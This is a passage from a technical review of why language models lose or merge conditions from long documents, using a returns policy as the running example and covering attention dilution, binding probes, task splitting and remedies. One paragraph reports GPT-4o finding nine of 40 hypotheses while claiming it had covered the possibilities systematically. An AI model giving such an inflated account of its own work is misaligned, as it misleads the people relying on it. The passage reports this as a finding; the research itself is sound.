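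With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in only a fifth of trials. Karim and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the model's activations. When the model had picked a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates, the probe recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

The 74% is the highest of four results. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe recovered 39%. In a harder task, where one key has three words and the question asks for the first, it recovered 35% with 256 tokens and 12% with 512. In both tasks, the probe could read the pair from the activations less often when the pair was farther away.

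Karim and colleagues also repeated the correct pair every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The improvement shows that the model can use a nearby pair, but not that it had kept the original one, because the repetition supplies the answer again. Repetition failed for Llama 3.2 3B on the harder task with 2,048 tokens, where the model had mostly stopped naming any of the candidate words.

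The probe is thus the main evidence that models hold values they don't use, but it might only detect that a certain word occurred in the text, without any link to KEY1. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) designed a test that rules this out. They gave 16 open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, eight random pairs of a noun and an action, followed by 64 random tokens. The models then had to name the action for one of the nouns. The researchers kept the list the same and asked about each noun in turn. On 15 of the 16 models, the probe picked the action paired with the noun in the question more often than guessing would, so it must have read the link between noun and action.

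However, the models held the right link in much less than 74% of their failures. Fourteen models made enough errors to measure. On their wrong answers, the probe found the right link about 32% of the time on average, and at most 65% for any model, compared with 12.5% for a guess among the eight actions. In the other errors, the model may have lost the link or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

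Ravulapalli and colleagues used the probe to detect errors by comparing its answer with the model's:

$$c = \begin{cases} +\,\text{probe confidence} & \text{if the probe and the model agree} \\ -\,\text{probe confidence} & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

A low score suggests that the model is wrong. The test is how often the score ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On this measure, the score beat the model's own confidence by 0.079. It beat a method that needs no probe by only 0.025, which could be due to chance. That method measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers.

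They then tried to repair the errors. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they shifted the model's activation towards the probe's answer and let the model finish. This test used six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 79% |
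| OLMo 2 7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 94% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 86% |

Shifts of the same size in a random direction corrected between 2% and 18% of wrong answers, so the probe's information accounted for most of the improvement. The probe-guided repair also made some correct answers wrong, and it barely improved overall accuracy for the two models that were already accurate.

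The results don't extend to all kinds of condition. Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried pairs that a later instruction overwrites and pairs that apply only within a stated part of the text. When the model was wrong on these, the probe did little better than guessing. Amended deadlines and limited-scope exceptions are conditions of this sort, so when a model gets them wrong, it may well have failed to store the right link.

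### From a wrong value to a merged rule

None of these experiments produced a merged condition. In nearly all of them, the model swapped values, giving one where it should have given another. The lists were short and artificial, the answers were usually a single word, and the researchers could look inside only open models, many of them small. Every question also named the item it was about, whereas a program that merges the returns policy has no branch for the product type, so the model never has to look up the clothing limit.

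A failure of binding could still lead to a merge. Suppose the link between electronics and 14 days is weak, and the model retrieves 30 days for both products. Two branches with the same limit are redundant, so the model would naturally write one test for everything. The conditions would then have merged before the model wrote the first line. This is an inference, since none of these researchers followed a model's activations while it turned a policy into code.

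Some evidence supports this explanation. Huang and colleagues found merged branches in specifications of very short programs, and the models did better when they handled one path at a time. The models Wang and Sun tested likewise did better when they had fewer categories to track in a stream of the same length. Binding also fails outside artificial lists. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes tests in which models carried out office tasks with software tools. The models never picked the wrong tool, but models from every family sometimes used the right tool on the wrong thing. These errors were also swaps, such as emailing the wrong Alex or moving an internal meeting about a product launch instead of the launch itself.

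Another possible explanation doesn't involve binding. Many returns policies have a single time limit for everything and accept only unopened goods. If a model's training data is full of such policies, and of programs that implement them, the model may write the familiar program even though it has stored both limits correctly. The three-branch program that Huang and colleagues describe fits this explanation better than one based on binding. The model's rule, that the result is some integer, would suit almost any function, and is neither a mixture of the three branch rules nor a copy of one of them. GPT-5 usually described the paths correctly, so it could evidently read the branches that it sometimes failed to specify.

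Changing the numbers in the policy could help tell the explanations apart. If the limits are 17 days for electronics and 43 for clothing, and a merged program uses 30 days, that limit must have come from training. If the program uses 43 days for everything, the number came from the policy, but the single test might still have come from training.

Karim and colleagues use a method that would separate these cases better. They blank out the passage that contains the answer, leave everything else in place and measure how often the model is still right, a rate they call the pseudo-prior. Applied to the returns policy, the method would show what a model writes when the two limits are hidden. If the program still has a single test for all products, the model writes one by default, and the policy text has to override that default.

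Karim and colleagues also calculate how much information the passage has to supply to do so. To raise the success rate from a pseudo-prior *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*, the model needs to use at least

$$p\log_2\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-p_0} \text{ bits}$$

A model that would write separate limits half the time anyway needs about 0.5 bits from the policy to do so 90% of the time, while a model that would do so only 5% of the time needs about 3.4 bits to reach the same rate. Both explanations can therefore be true of the same error, because a weak link that is enough for an ordinary rule may not be enough for one that differs sharply from what the model usually writes.

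## Why do conditions get dropped?

When a returns program lacks the gift rule, the program alone doesn't show how the rule got lost. The model may have made too little use of the rule while reading the policy, or it may have processed the rule but left it out of the program. Errors in reading should depend on what else is in the input, while errors in writing should depend on how much the model has to write.

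### A fixed amount of attention

The weights in an attention lookup come from a function known as softmax. If the input has *n* tokens with scores *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>n</sub>, token *i* receives the share

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points more than all the others, which score the same. Its share is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n - 1}$$

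If one token scores 10 points higher than each of the others, it gets *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times as much attention as any one of them. With the same score, its share of the total attention is 96% among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000, and 2% among a million. To keep 96% among a million tokens, its lead would have to grow from 10 points to about 17.

Similar tokens take far more attention away from the relevant token than irrelevant ones do. A token that scores just 1 point below the relevant one takes as much attention as 8,100 of the irrelevant tokens. By this arithmetic, a few near-copies of a rule can draw more attention away from it than fifty pages of unrelated text.

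Real models are more robust than this toy case. Their parallel lookups, called attention heads, each have their own scores, and only one head needs to find the gift rule. Heads in early layers can also copy information about the rule to later tokens, which gives later layers more places to find it. Training can also increase the 10-point lead by teaching a model to score relevant tokens higher. In *FocuSFT* (2026), a model with ordinary extra training directed 13.5% of its attention to the content of the input on a 4,096-token sample of an agent's work, while a model trained with a method designed to counter dilution directed 41.4%.

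### Length or competition?

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) gave five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters a text containing a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and asked for the code. In the same trials, Liu recorded the models' errors and the share of attention that sentence received from the eight heads that had attended to it most in a short text.

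Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens, when the filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. Its accuracy fell to 11–21% when the filler was sentences in the same form as the one with the answer, giving codes for the river and other things. Over 126,473 trials, the share of attention left on the right sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's losses stayed low until that share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

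Nearly all the loss in accuracy came from sentences that gave a second code for the river. The text doesn't mark either code as correct, so part of the loss comes from the question's ambiguity. Codes for other things did little harm. Without a second river code, the models were right 97% to 100% of the time in texts of up to 2,048 tokens. In a returns policy, the clothing deadline is more like a code for another thing, while an outdated deadline the shop forgot to delete is like a second river code. Liu observed attention without altering it, so the low share of attention may accompany the errors without causing them.

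The study also weakens the best evidence that length alone hurts performance. Du and colleagues hid the filler from the model and still measured large losses. When Liu hid 32,000 tokens of filler in the code task, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 percentage points, but it lost nothing when the same filler was visible. Hiding the filler leaves a gap in the positions that does not occur in training, and this gap seems to cause the losses.

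The question is still open for reasoning tasks. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text and 53.9% with the same text hidden. It scored 36.0% with blank spaces, so they aren't a neutral filler either. Liu didn't test visible text beyond 4,096 tokens on these questions.

### Scaling the scores with length

If a relevant token needs a bigger lead in a longer text, the model can widen all leads as the text grows. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by *s* log *n*, where *s* is a number the model learns:

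$$\text{share}_i = \frac{e^{\lambda z_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{\lambda z_k}}, \qquad \lambda = s\log n$$

With *s* = 0.145, the scores stay the same at 1,000 tokens and double at a million. The toy case then looks like this:

| Tokens | Lead of 10, ordinary softmax | Lead of 10, scaled | Lead of 5, ordinary softmax | Lead of 5, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 96% | 13% | 13% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 99% | 0.15% | 4% |
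| 1,000,000 | 2% | 99.8% | 0.015% | 2% |

If a token's score leads the others by more than 1/*s*, or about 6.9 points here, its share approaches 100% as the text grows. With a smaller lead, the share still shrinks, but more slowly than without scaling. Scaling therefore helps the model keep a condition that it already scores well above everything else, but it can't separate two that score almost the same.

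Nakanishi chose the logarithm after letting a small model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for every length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned values followed a logarithmic curve. A model trained with the scaled version could then find a seven-digit number in texts about ten times longer than any in its training, while the ordinary model failed beyond short texts. But Nakanishi had also changed how all the models encode positions, without retraining them. This hurt the ordinary model even on short texts, so dilution may not fully explain its failure.

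Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, proved that log *n* is the right order of magnitude in a simplified model where all tokens are about equally similar. They multiply the scores by γ log *n*. If ρ is the similarity between any two tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critical value is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Below a critical level of sharpening, every token averages over the whole text and the tokens become more and more alike. Above it, each token attends only to itself and attention does nothing useful. The critical level is 2 for a similarity of 0.5 and 10 for a similarity of 0.9, so a text full of similar items needs much more sharpening.

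The log *n* rule depends on these assumptions. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the tokens as random points and get the same kinds of behaviour, but the critical multiplier grows as a power of *n*. They conclude that the right scaling depends on how the scores of competing tokens are distributed.

Some models already use such a correction, so the plain softmax calculation overstates dilution in them. Chen and colleagues' examples include the open Qwen models and YaRN, a method for extending context windows.

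### Ten thousand documents in one input

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, tested dilution on inputs of up to about a million tokens, where it should matter most. They labeled each document with a random four-digit code and trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a collection of documents and a question, then give the code of the document that answers it. The collections held 256 documents in training and up to 10,000 in the tests. Many of the extra documents resembled the right answer to one of the questions.

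The table shows results for 400 questions from a collection of web searches:

| | 500 documents | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right document named | 95.8% | 75.2% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |
| Right document's part of the attention output | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Named with scaled softmax | 95.5% | 74.5% | 49.8% | 33.8% | 16.5% |
| Named with a shortlist of 256 documents | 96.0% | 74.5% | 50.7% | 38.2% | 18.8% |
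| Named by an ordinary search model | 95.5% | 75.2% | 52.8% | 38.5% | 20.2% |

The second row comes from the layer where the model determines the first digit of the code. Gollapudi and colleagues split that layer's attention output into the part from the right document and the part from all the others. The total output shrank by only about a third, so later layers still received a strong signal, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents.

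With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, but the model named it for only 18.8%. Some of the information present in the layer therefore didn't reach the answer, just as models can fail to use stored links. With 10,000 documents, at least one head ranked the right document first for only 8% of questions.

Gollapudi and colleagues tried two main remedies, Nakanishi's scaled softmax and document-level sparse attention. In the second, the model ranks all documents by its own attention scores partway through and uses only the top 256 in the later layers. Both remedies recovered most of the lost performance. Another method, which adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator so that an attention head can leave some attention unused, raised the result for 10,000 documents only from 0.2% to 2.5%.

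The last row of the table shows an ordinary search model, which compares the question with each document separately, so documents can't dilute each other's attention. Its accuracy still fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, because a larger collection contains more documents that look right. On these questions, dilution explains only the gap between the search model and BlockSearch. On HotpotQA, where fewer wrong documents look right, the search model fell only to 79.5%, while BlockSearch fell from 97.0% to 0.5%. The shortlist brought BlockSearch back to 78.5%, so dilution probably caused nearly all of that loss.

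Gollapudi and colleagues also gave the web questions to Gemini 3 Flash, whose score fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000. They take this as a sign that the collapse isn't specific to their model. But 16.2% is close to the search model's result, so the lookalikes alone could account for most of Gemini's decline.

Few policies are close to this long. In the toy case, the relevant token still gets 69% of the attention in a text of 10,000 tokens, without any scaling. So the number of tokens is unlikely to be why a current model drops a condition from a ten-page policy, though similar conditions could still compete with one another for attention.

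### What a single token can carry

A model picks each new token using the final activation of the last token so far. This activation is a list of numbers that is the same length for a rulebook as for a single sentence, and whatever the model has learned from the input must pass through it. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting loss of information over-squashing, a term from research on neural networks that process graphs.

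"Transformers need glasses!" (Barbero et al., 2024) proves that some different inputs become almost impossible for a language model to tell apart. One example is a long text and a copy in which the last token appears once more. Under certain assumptions about how the model encodes positions, the final activations of the two texts get closer and closer as the text grows. Computers store activations with limited precision, so at some length the difference disappears and the model has to give both texts the same answer. In Gemma 7B, the difference came close to that limit after about 50 repetitions of the same digit. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied.

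Gemini 1.5 showed a similar weakness when asked for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" at around 300 digits, but did much better when the zero came first. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an early token can reach the final activation through many later ones. In a text of five tokens and a model with three layers, the first token has 15 routes to the final activation, compared with one for the last token.

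Softmax also makes counting difficult, because a lookup returns an average, and the average of ten identical items is the same as the average of eleven. Gemini 1.5 very often answered 100 when asked to add up a long row of ones, whatever the true total was. This may be partly why models struggle to tell whether a list of conditions is complete.

But conditions in a policy differ from each other much more than the 1s in a sequence of 1s do, and a model writing a program can look back at the policy for every token. Over-squashing should therefore matter most when a single step depends on the whole document, such as deciding that the program covers every condition and can end. Barbero, Banino and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

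Models seem to learn to avoid mixing too much information between tokens. Many heads direct most of their attention to the first token, usually a marker with no meaning of its own. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this lets a head do almost nothing, because the first token passes on very little information. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the first token.

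If this explanation is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more idle heads. In Llama 3.1, the first token received at least 80% of the attention in 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78% of heads in the 405-billion-parameter model. Small models that the researchers trained on 128-token texts hardly developed this attention pattern, while models trained on longer texts did.

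Low attention to a document's content is not always a fault, since many heads may be idle for good reason. However, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that when half of the attention goes to the first token, the loss hurts more at a million tokens than at four thousand, because many more tokens must share the other half.

### Leaving out a condition while writing

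A model can read a condition correctly and still not write it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LongGenBench*, ran an early test that separates the two steps. They gave models about 35 school mathematics problems at once and asked for all the answers in one response. In a control, the models received the same long input but had to answer only one problem:

| | One problem at a time | Long input, one answer | Long input, all answers |
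|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.1% | 74.3% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.2% | 86.1% | 85.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo had no trouble reading the long input, so its 19-point loss came from having to write all the answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost almost nothing. The control had only 20 rounds per model, so its figures are rough. Accuracy also fell from the first problem in a response to the last, but Liu and colleagues had sorted the problems from shortest to longest, so the later ones were probably harder.

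A different test with nearly the same name, *LongGenbench* by Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025), involves writing texts of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens with requirements at particular places. Kutomanov reports that at 16,000 tokens, Qwen2-72B wrote 94.3% of the assigned parts but met only 24.0% of these requirements. At 32,000 tokens, it wrote 66.2% of the parts. The presence of every section is therefore poor evidence that the model met the conditions within them.

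*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) found the same tendency in stories with a required length and number of sections. Most models came close to their targets below about 10,000 tokens or 50 sections and fell short beyond that. One small model, LongWriter-llama3.1-8B, met the targets even for the longest requests, so the other models' shortfalls probably have more to do with training than with a limit imposed by model size.

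Models also follow instructions more selectively in longer outputs. In *LongWeave* (2025), the best models scored nearly 60% on texts of 1,000 tokens and about 40% on texts of 8,000. The largest category of errors, at 30.4%, was what the study calls selective instruction execution, while problems with length made up 12.4%. Scores also dropped when the input was long, so not all of these losses arose during writing.

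Models also stop before they have finished. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a request for eight to ten challenges in AI alignment. GPT-4o listed five and ended without mentioning the rest. In *HypoSpace* (2025), models had to list every hypothesis that fit a set of observations. For one problem with 40 valid hypotheses, GPT-4o found nine and said it had covered the possibilities systematically. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped because they considered their lists sufficient. The task involves no long document, so the models can't have missed items while reading one. They mostly listed the simple hypotheses and neglected the complicated ones, which in a policy would be the exceptions.

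A model that aims for a short answer can also lose conditions by compressing them. "Returns within 30 days, some exclusions apply" mentions every part of the returns policy but omits details needed to write the correct program. None of these studies separates compression from stopping early. The missing details should differ, since a model that stops early loses whatever it would have written last, while compression can remove details anywhere.

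### Telling the two apart

A model can drop a condition because it overlooked the condition when reading or left it out when writing. *ExtractBench* (2026) tests systems on extracting requested records from business documents. With long documents, the values they returned were often right, but many records were missing. This result fits both explanations, because a long document may make records harder to find and also contains more records to write down.

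Changing only the reading or only the writing would separate them:

| Change | If the model lost the condition while reading | If it lost the condition while writing |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the condition alone, with the full document | Often still wrong | Right |
| Delete text that sets no conditions | Fewer omissions | No change |
| Ask for only the part of the program that needs the condition | Still missing | Present |
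| Move the condition within the document, but not within the program | Omissions change | No change |
| Ask for the program's parts in a different order | No change | Omissions move to other parts |

Several studies have made one of these changes. The control in LongGenBench makes the change in the first row, and its result suggests that the problem arises during writing for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Iyer and colleagues let a model write a more compact workflow from the same input, and omissions fell by more than half, which also suggests a problem with writing.

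Other results suggest that models lose conditions while reading. *You don't need long context* (2026) compared models that read a whole document with agents that opened only the parts they needed. Using agents raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on RULER from 62.5% to 95.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 65.5% to 96.4%. RULER answers are short, so models have little to leave out while writing. But the agents could choose what to open, so the gain may come partly from searching as well as from shorter inputs. Kutomanov describes a similar result for MMMT-IF, in which requirements accumulate over a dialogue. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22.3 percentage points, although the models had to write the same answers.

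The first row of the table can mislead because a question about the gift rule gives the model a cue that a request for the whole program doesn't. The model's reasoning is better evidence, if the user can see it. A model that mentions the gift rule while planning but omits it from the program has clearly read the rule, like the models that pointed out a danger in their database code but didn't fix it.

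The two kinds of loss can also make each other worse, because a long program adds many tokens that resemble the policy's rules. If the model has just written a branch for electronics, that branch repeats the words "electronics" and "14 days" and competes for attention with the parts of the policy the model hasn't yet turned into code.

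## What keeps conditions apart in a long document?

Giving a model less to read helps when it overlooks conditions while reading. Du and colleagues, for example, had models copy out the relevant text and answer from the copy. If a model leaves conditions out while writing, it helps to ask for less at a time, as Huang and colleagues did by having models specify one path of a program per call. Every remedy has a drawback, usually extra model calls or a new step at which conditions can be lost.

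### Splitting the document

The most direct way to shorten the input is to split the document, have a model work on each piece, and join the results in a final call. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, trace the errors of such a system to three sources:

- Task noise is what the split itself destroys. Some answers depend on text in several pieces, so the system loses them even if every call works perfectly.
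- Aggregator noise comes from mistakes in joining results that were right.
- Model noise comes from mistakes within the pieces, which grow with the length of the text a model reads.

Each source leaves a share ρ of the score intact, and the shares multiply:

$$\rho_{\text{system}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{aggregator}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

If the three shares are 90%, 95% and 80%, the system keeps their product, about 68% of the possible score. Xu and colleagues define the loss as −ln ρ, which turns the product into a sum. If the pieces have a fixed size and the loss per piece is limited, the total loss grows at most in proportion to the document's length. If the loss of a model that reads everything at once grows faster than that, splitting the document must give a lower loss beyond some length.

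If a model follows each of *N* conditions with the same probability *p*, its loss on the whole set is −*N* ln *p*. This loss is proportional to *N*, so splitting the set gains nothing. Splitting helps only if *p* falls as conditions accumulate, as it did in Eliav's essay test. Between 10 and 40 rules, Claude Sonnet 5's loss grew about 22-fold, whereas a constant *p* would have made it grow fourfold. Nobody can split an essay's rules, because they all apply to the same text, but a returns policy divides fairly naturally by product.

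Xu and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on texts of 128,000 tokens, cut into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The size of the pieces hardly mattered when the task was to look up a value by its key. Splitting helped with summaries, questions about a text, and searches such as finding the second smallest number in a long list. On these tasks, weaker models working on pieces often beat a stronger model that read the whole text. Splitting did worse when models had to work out which character's name was missing from a script, because the clues were spread over the whole text.

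The best size for the pieces of a split document depends on the task and the model. For question answering, it was 16,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 70B and 32,000 for GPT-4o mini, while Lairgi and colleagues chose pieces of under 400 tokens for extracting facts. Testing each size on ten documents was enough to find one that scored within 0.01 of the best. Newer models' performance drops less on long inputs, so probably only longer documents need splitting for them.

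### When the gift rule is in another piece

Suppose software cuts the returns policy after the electronics condition. One call reads about electronics, and another reads about clothing and gifts. Each writes the code for its own piece:

```python
def return_electronics(days, opened, gift):   # piece 1
    return "refund" if days <= 14 and not opened else "refuse"

def return_clothing(days, opened, gift):      # piece 2
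    if days > 30:
        return "refuse"
    return "store credit" if gift else "refund"
```

Both calls followed the text they were given, but a customer who returns an unopened phone received as a gift now gets money instead of store credit. The final call can't fix this if it receives only the two functions, because neither function shows that the gift rule covers every product. This error is task noise, and a better model wouldn't remove it.

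Xu and colleagues also tried repeating 1,000 tokens of text on both sides of each cut, which made little difference. An overlap helps only with rules next to the cut.

Changing what each call returns helped. Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number in a list, and software has split the list into (3, 8, 9) and (5, 6, 7). The right answer is 5, but if each call returns the second smallest number in its piece, the final call receives only 8 and 6. Xu and colleagues use a planning model that rewrites the instruction so that each call returns the two smallest numbers in its piece. The final call then receives 3, 8, 5 and 6, and can find the answer.

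For a policy, each call would similarly return conditions and the products they cover, instead of code. The second call would return the rule that gifts earn store credit and note that the text names no product. A final call could then write the program from the complete list, but it would have to write every branch at once, which is the step where the models tested by Iyer and colleagues omitted rules. Copying general rules into every piece avoids that step, but someone first has to recognise which rules are general.

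### Listing the conditions first

In *ReqGenX*, Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can turn a document into a list of single statements, called atoms, using seven software specifications totaling 31,454 words. A model split each section into atoms, with instructions to keep qualifiers, conditions, limits and scope. A second model then judged whether each atom was faithful to the source, made only one claim and was specific enough to use. The system revised the atoms that failed.

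The atoms rarely contained anything the source didn't support. In most combinations of document and model, fewer than 3% did, though the highest figure was 9.2%. Coverage of the source varied much more, from 35.6% to 93.5%. The lowest figure was for GPT-4o on a specification for a library system, while all three models covered around 90% of another document.

The coverage figures are rough. Ayon and colleagues cut the source into overlapping pairs of sentences and counted a pair as covered if at least one atom was similar enough to it. A pair with two separate claims may not closely match either of the two correct atoms, so good splitting can look like loss. So can the revisions' deliberate removal of vague or redundant text. Coverage can also miss a real loss, because an atom that drops the word "unless" can still be similar enough to count.

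Bundled claims were the most common reason for a revision, at 30.4%. Few other figures on remedies come close to counting merges, but this one describes drafts, and after revision between 76% and 100% of atoms passed as single claims. Another 20.4% of revisions concerned wording that depended on its context. For example, one atom reads "It must run with all the operating systems that Qt supports", and only the previous sentence explains what "it" is. Exceptions often depend on the rule before them in the same way.

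The judge rarely flagged missing atoms, and Ayon and colleagues conclude that the models produced too many weak atoms more often than too few. But the low coverage of some documents suggests that the judge also overlooked gaps, much as models in AbsenceBench failed to detect deleted lines.

A list of atoms also doesn't record how the atoms combine. If the electronics condition is split into "within 14 days" and "unopened", a program must require both. Under the Australian telecoms code, a company needs only one of several grounds to close a complaint. Ayon and colleagues store each atom's source section and type, but a list meant for writing code also needs the connectives, such as "and" and "or", and the rule that each exception limits.

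Each further step loses more of the source. After a model turned the atoms into requirements documents of various types, between 52.7% and 84.2% of the source survived both steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and as little as 23.5% with GPT-4o. Writing the program from both the list and the original text is therefore safer than writing it from the list alone.

### Grouping requirements before writing tests

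Ayman, Sedik and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements*, use software to group requirements with similar descriptions instead of isolating each one. A model then writes tests for each requirement, given a sample of its group and neighbouring groups, and afterwards writes tests for whole groups.

Grouping could itself cause merges. Some requirements fit no group (up to 18% in one dataset), but the software assigns them to the nearest one anyway. The gift rule, which shares hardly any words with the product rules, might be grouped this way. Grouping by similarity also shows the model the most easily confused conditions together.

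The results are mostly reassuring but not conclusive. Ayman and colleagues counted a test as an error if it was clearly more similar to another requirement than to its own, which is closer to swapping requirements than merging them. Showing the model the group of requirements lowered the error rate in five of seven datasets and raised it slightly in the other two, but between 15% and 28% of tests were still errors. Each requirement also keeps its own tests, so grouping adds information without reducing several requirements to one case.

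The group tests cover situations that a test of one requirement can't. In a parking system, one requirement is to escalate warnings as the car approaches an object, and another is to put avoiding a collision ahead of completing the manoeuvre. A group test checks that the system warns the driver and stops parking at the same time. The returns policy needs a similar test for a gift that arrives too late, where the refusal should take precedence over the store credit.

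### Leaving the counting to software

A model that has found every condition may still lose count of them, and software can do the counting instead. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why attention, which returns averages, is poorly suited to counting. The averages of separate pieces aren't enough to compute the average of the whole. For example, the lists (0, 2) and (1) both average 1, but adding a 0 to each changes the averages to 2/3 and 1/2.

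Song and colleagues instead keep a small table of 2,048 slots beside the model. The software converts each item's name into a slot and a score, and each slot keeps its highest score. A repeated item produces the same slot and score, so it doesn't change the table. To combine the tables for two parts of a document, the software takes the higher score in each slot, which gives the same table as reading both parts in one go. The software then uses the scores to estimate the number of distinct items, with a typical error of about 2.3%.

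The researchers turned OOLONG texts into decisions, such as whether more than 100 users had reported an error. On the 94 questions that fitted in the context window, Qwen 3.6 answered 96.8% correctly with the table and 57.4% with the best method that read the whole text. Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 79.8% to 100%. But the software took the items' names and categories from the dataset's labels, so the models didn't have to extract anything. Ordinary code written by the model got every answer right, but Qwen used about 1,260 output tokens per question instead of about two.

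A policy has few enough conditions for ordinary code to keep an exact list. Deciding which items are the same is harder. If a model names two different time limits "return deadline", the software will treat them as duplicates and keep only one, merging conditions the list was meant to keep separate. Names need to include the trigger, as in "return deadline, electronics".

### Letting the model search the document

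In a recursive language model, software stores the document outside the context window, as a variable in a programming session. The model writes code to inspect and split the document, then calls itself on the pieces. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which describes this method, repeated the original experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. It found that models can also make redundant calls, which use extra time and tokens and can spoil the format of the answer.

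The evidence favours recursion mainly for very long inputs. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, GPT-5 answered 199 OOLONG questions averaging 629,000 tokens. It scored about 5 points higher as a recursive language model, and 13 points higher as a coding agent, than when it received the whole text. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) reports that below 131,000 tokens, recursive models often did worse than the same model reading the text directly. A ten-page policy is far shorter than that. These tests score final answers, so they don't show whether the model kept similar items separate.

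*Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (Pham, 2026) describes a method in which a model reads a document once and compiles it into short linked pages, which it consults for every later question. This index would suit a rulebook because it records where in the document each detail came from and keeps both values when two passages give different ones. A 14-day limit in one passage therefore wouldn't replace a 30-day limit in another.

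GPT-5 answered 55.9% of 295 questions about film scripts correctly with the index and 52.9% with the full script, a difference of about nine questions. Answering with the index took about a tenth as many input tokens, but building it took 2.1 million tokens. Nobody has tested this kind of index on rules, where a summary page can leave out an exception.

### Training for long inputs

Scaling the softmax with length changes the model's design to widen the lead of relevant tokens. *FocuSFT* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) changes the training instead. For each training example, the method first adjusts a small temporary add-on to the model until the model predicts that example's response better. It then updates the model itself with the add-on in place, and discards the add-on. The idea is that the add-on makes the model concentrate on the relevant content while it learns.

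They tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 3,000 examples of up to 4,096 tokens. The tests placed facts in long stories, or required the model to find the most common words in a text:

| Accuracy at 16,000 tokens | Ordinary training | FocuSFT |
|---|---|---|
| Most common words (aggregation) | 72.9% | 81.1% |
| One fact | 57% | 52% |
| Two facts | 19% | 31% |
| Order of events | 37% | 67% |

The gains came on tasks that require combining scattered information. Applying a policy is more like these tasks than like looking up one fact. Training took 1.71 times as long, but using the model adds no overhead.

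It is less clear that reducing dilution produced the gains. Pei and colleagues also let input tokens attend to later tokens during training, which they credit with almost eliminating attention to the first few tokens. By itself, this change lowered accuracy on the story questions from 70.2% to 65.4% at 4,000 tokens, while the temporary add-on alone raised it to 82.4%. Attention to the first tokens therefore does not seem to have been the main obstacle, which fits the view that many heads are idle for good reason.

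### Rules that disappear during long sessions

An agent that works for hours can fill its context window. The software running it then usually has the model summarise the session and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the model no longer has access to anything the summary omits.

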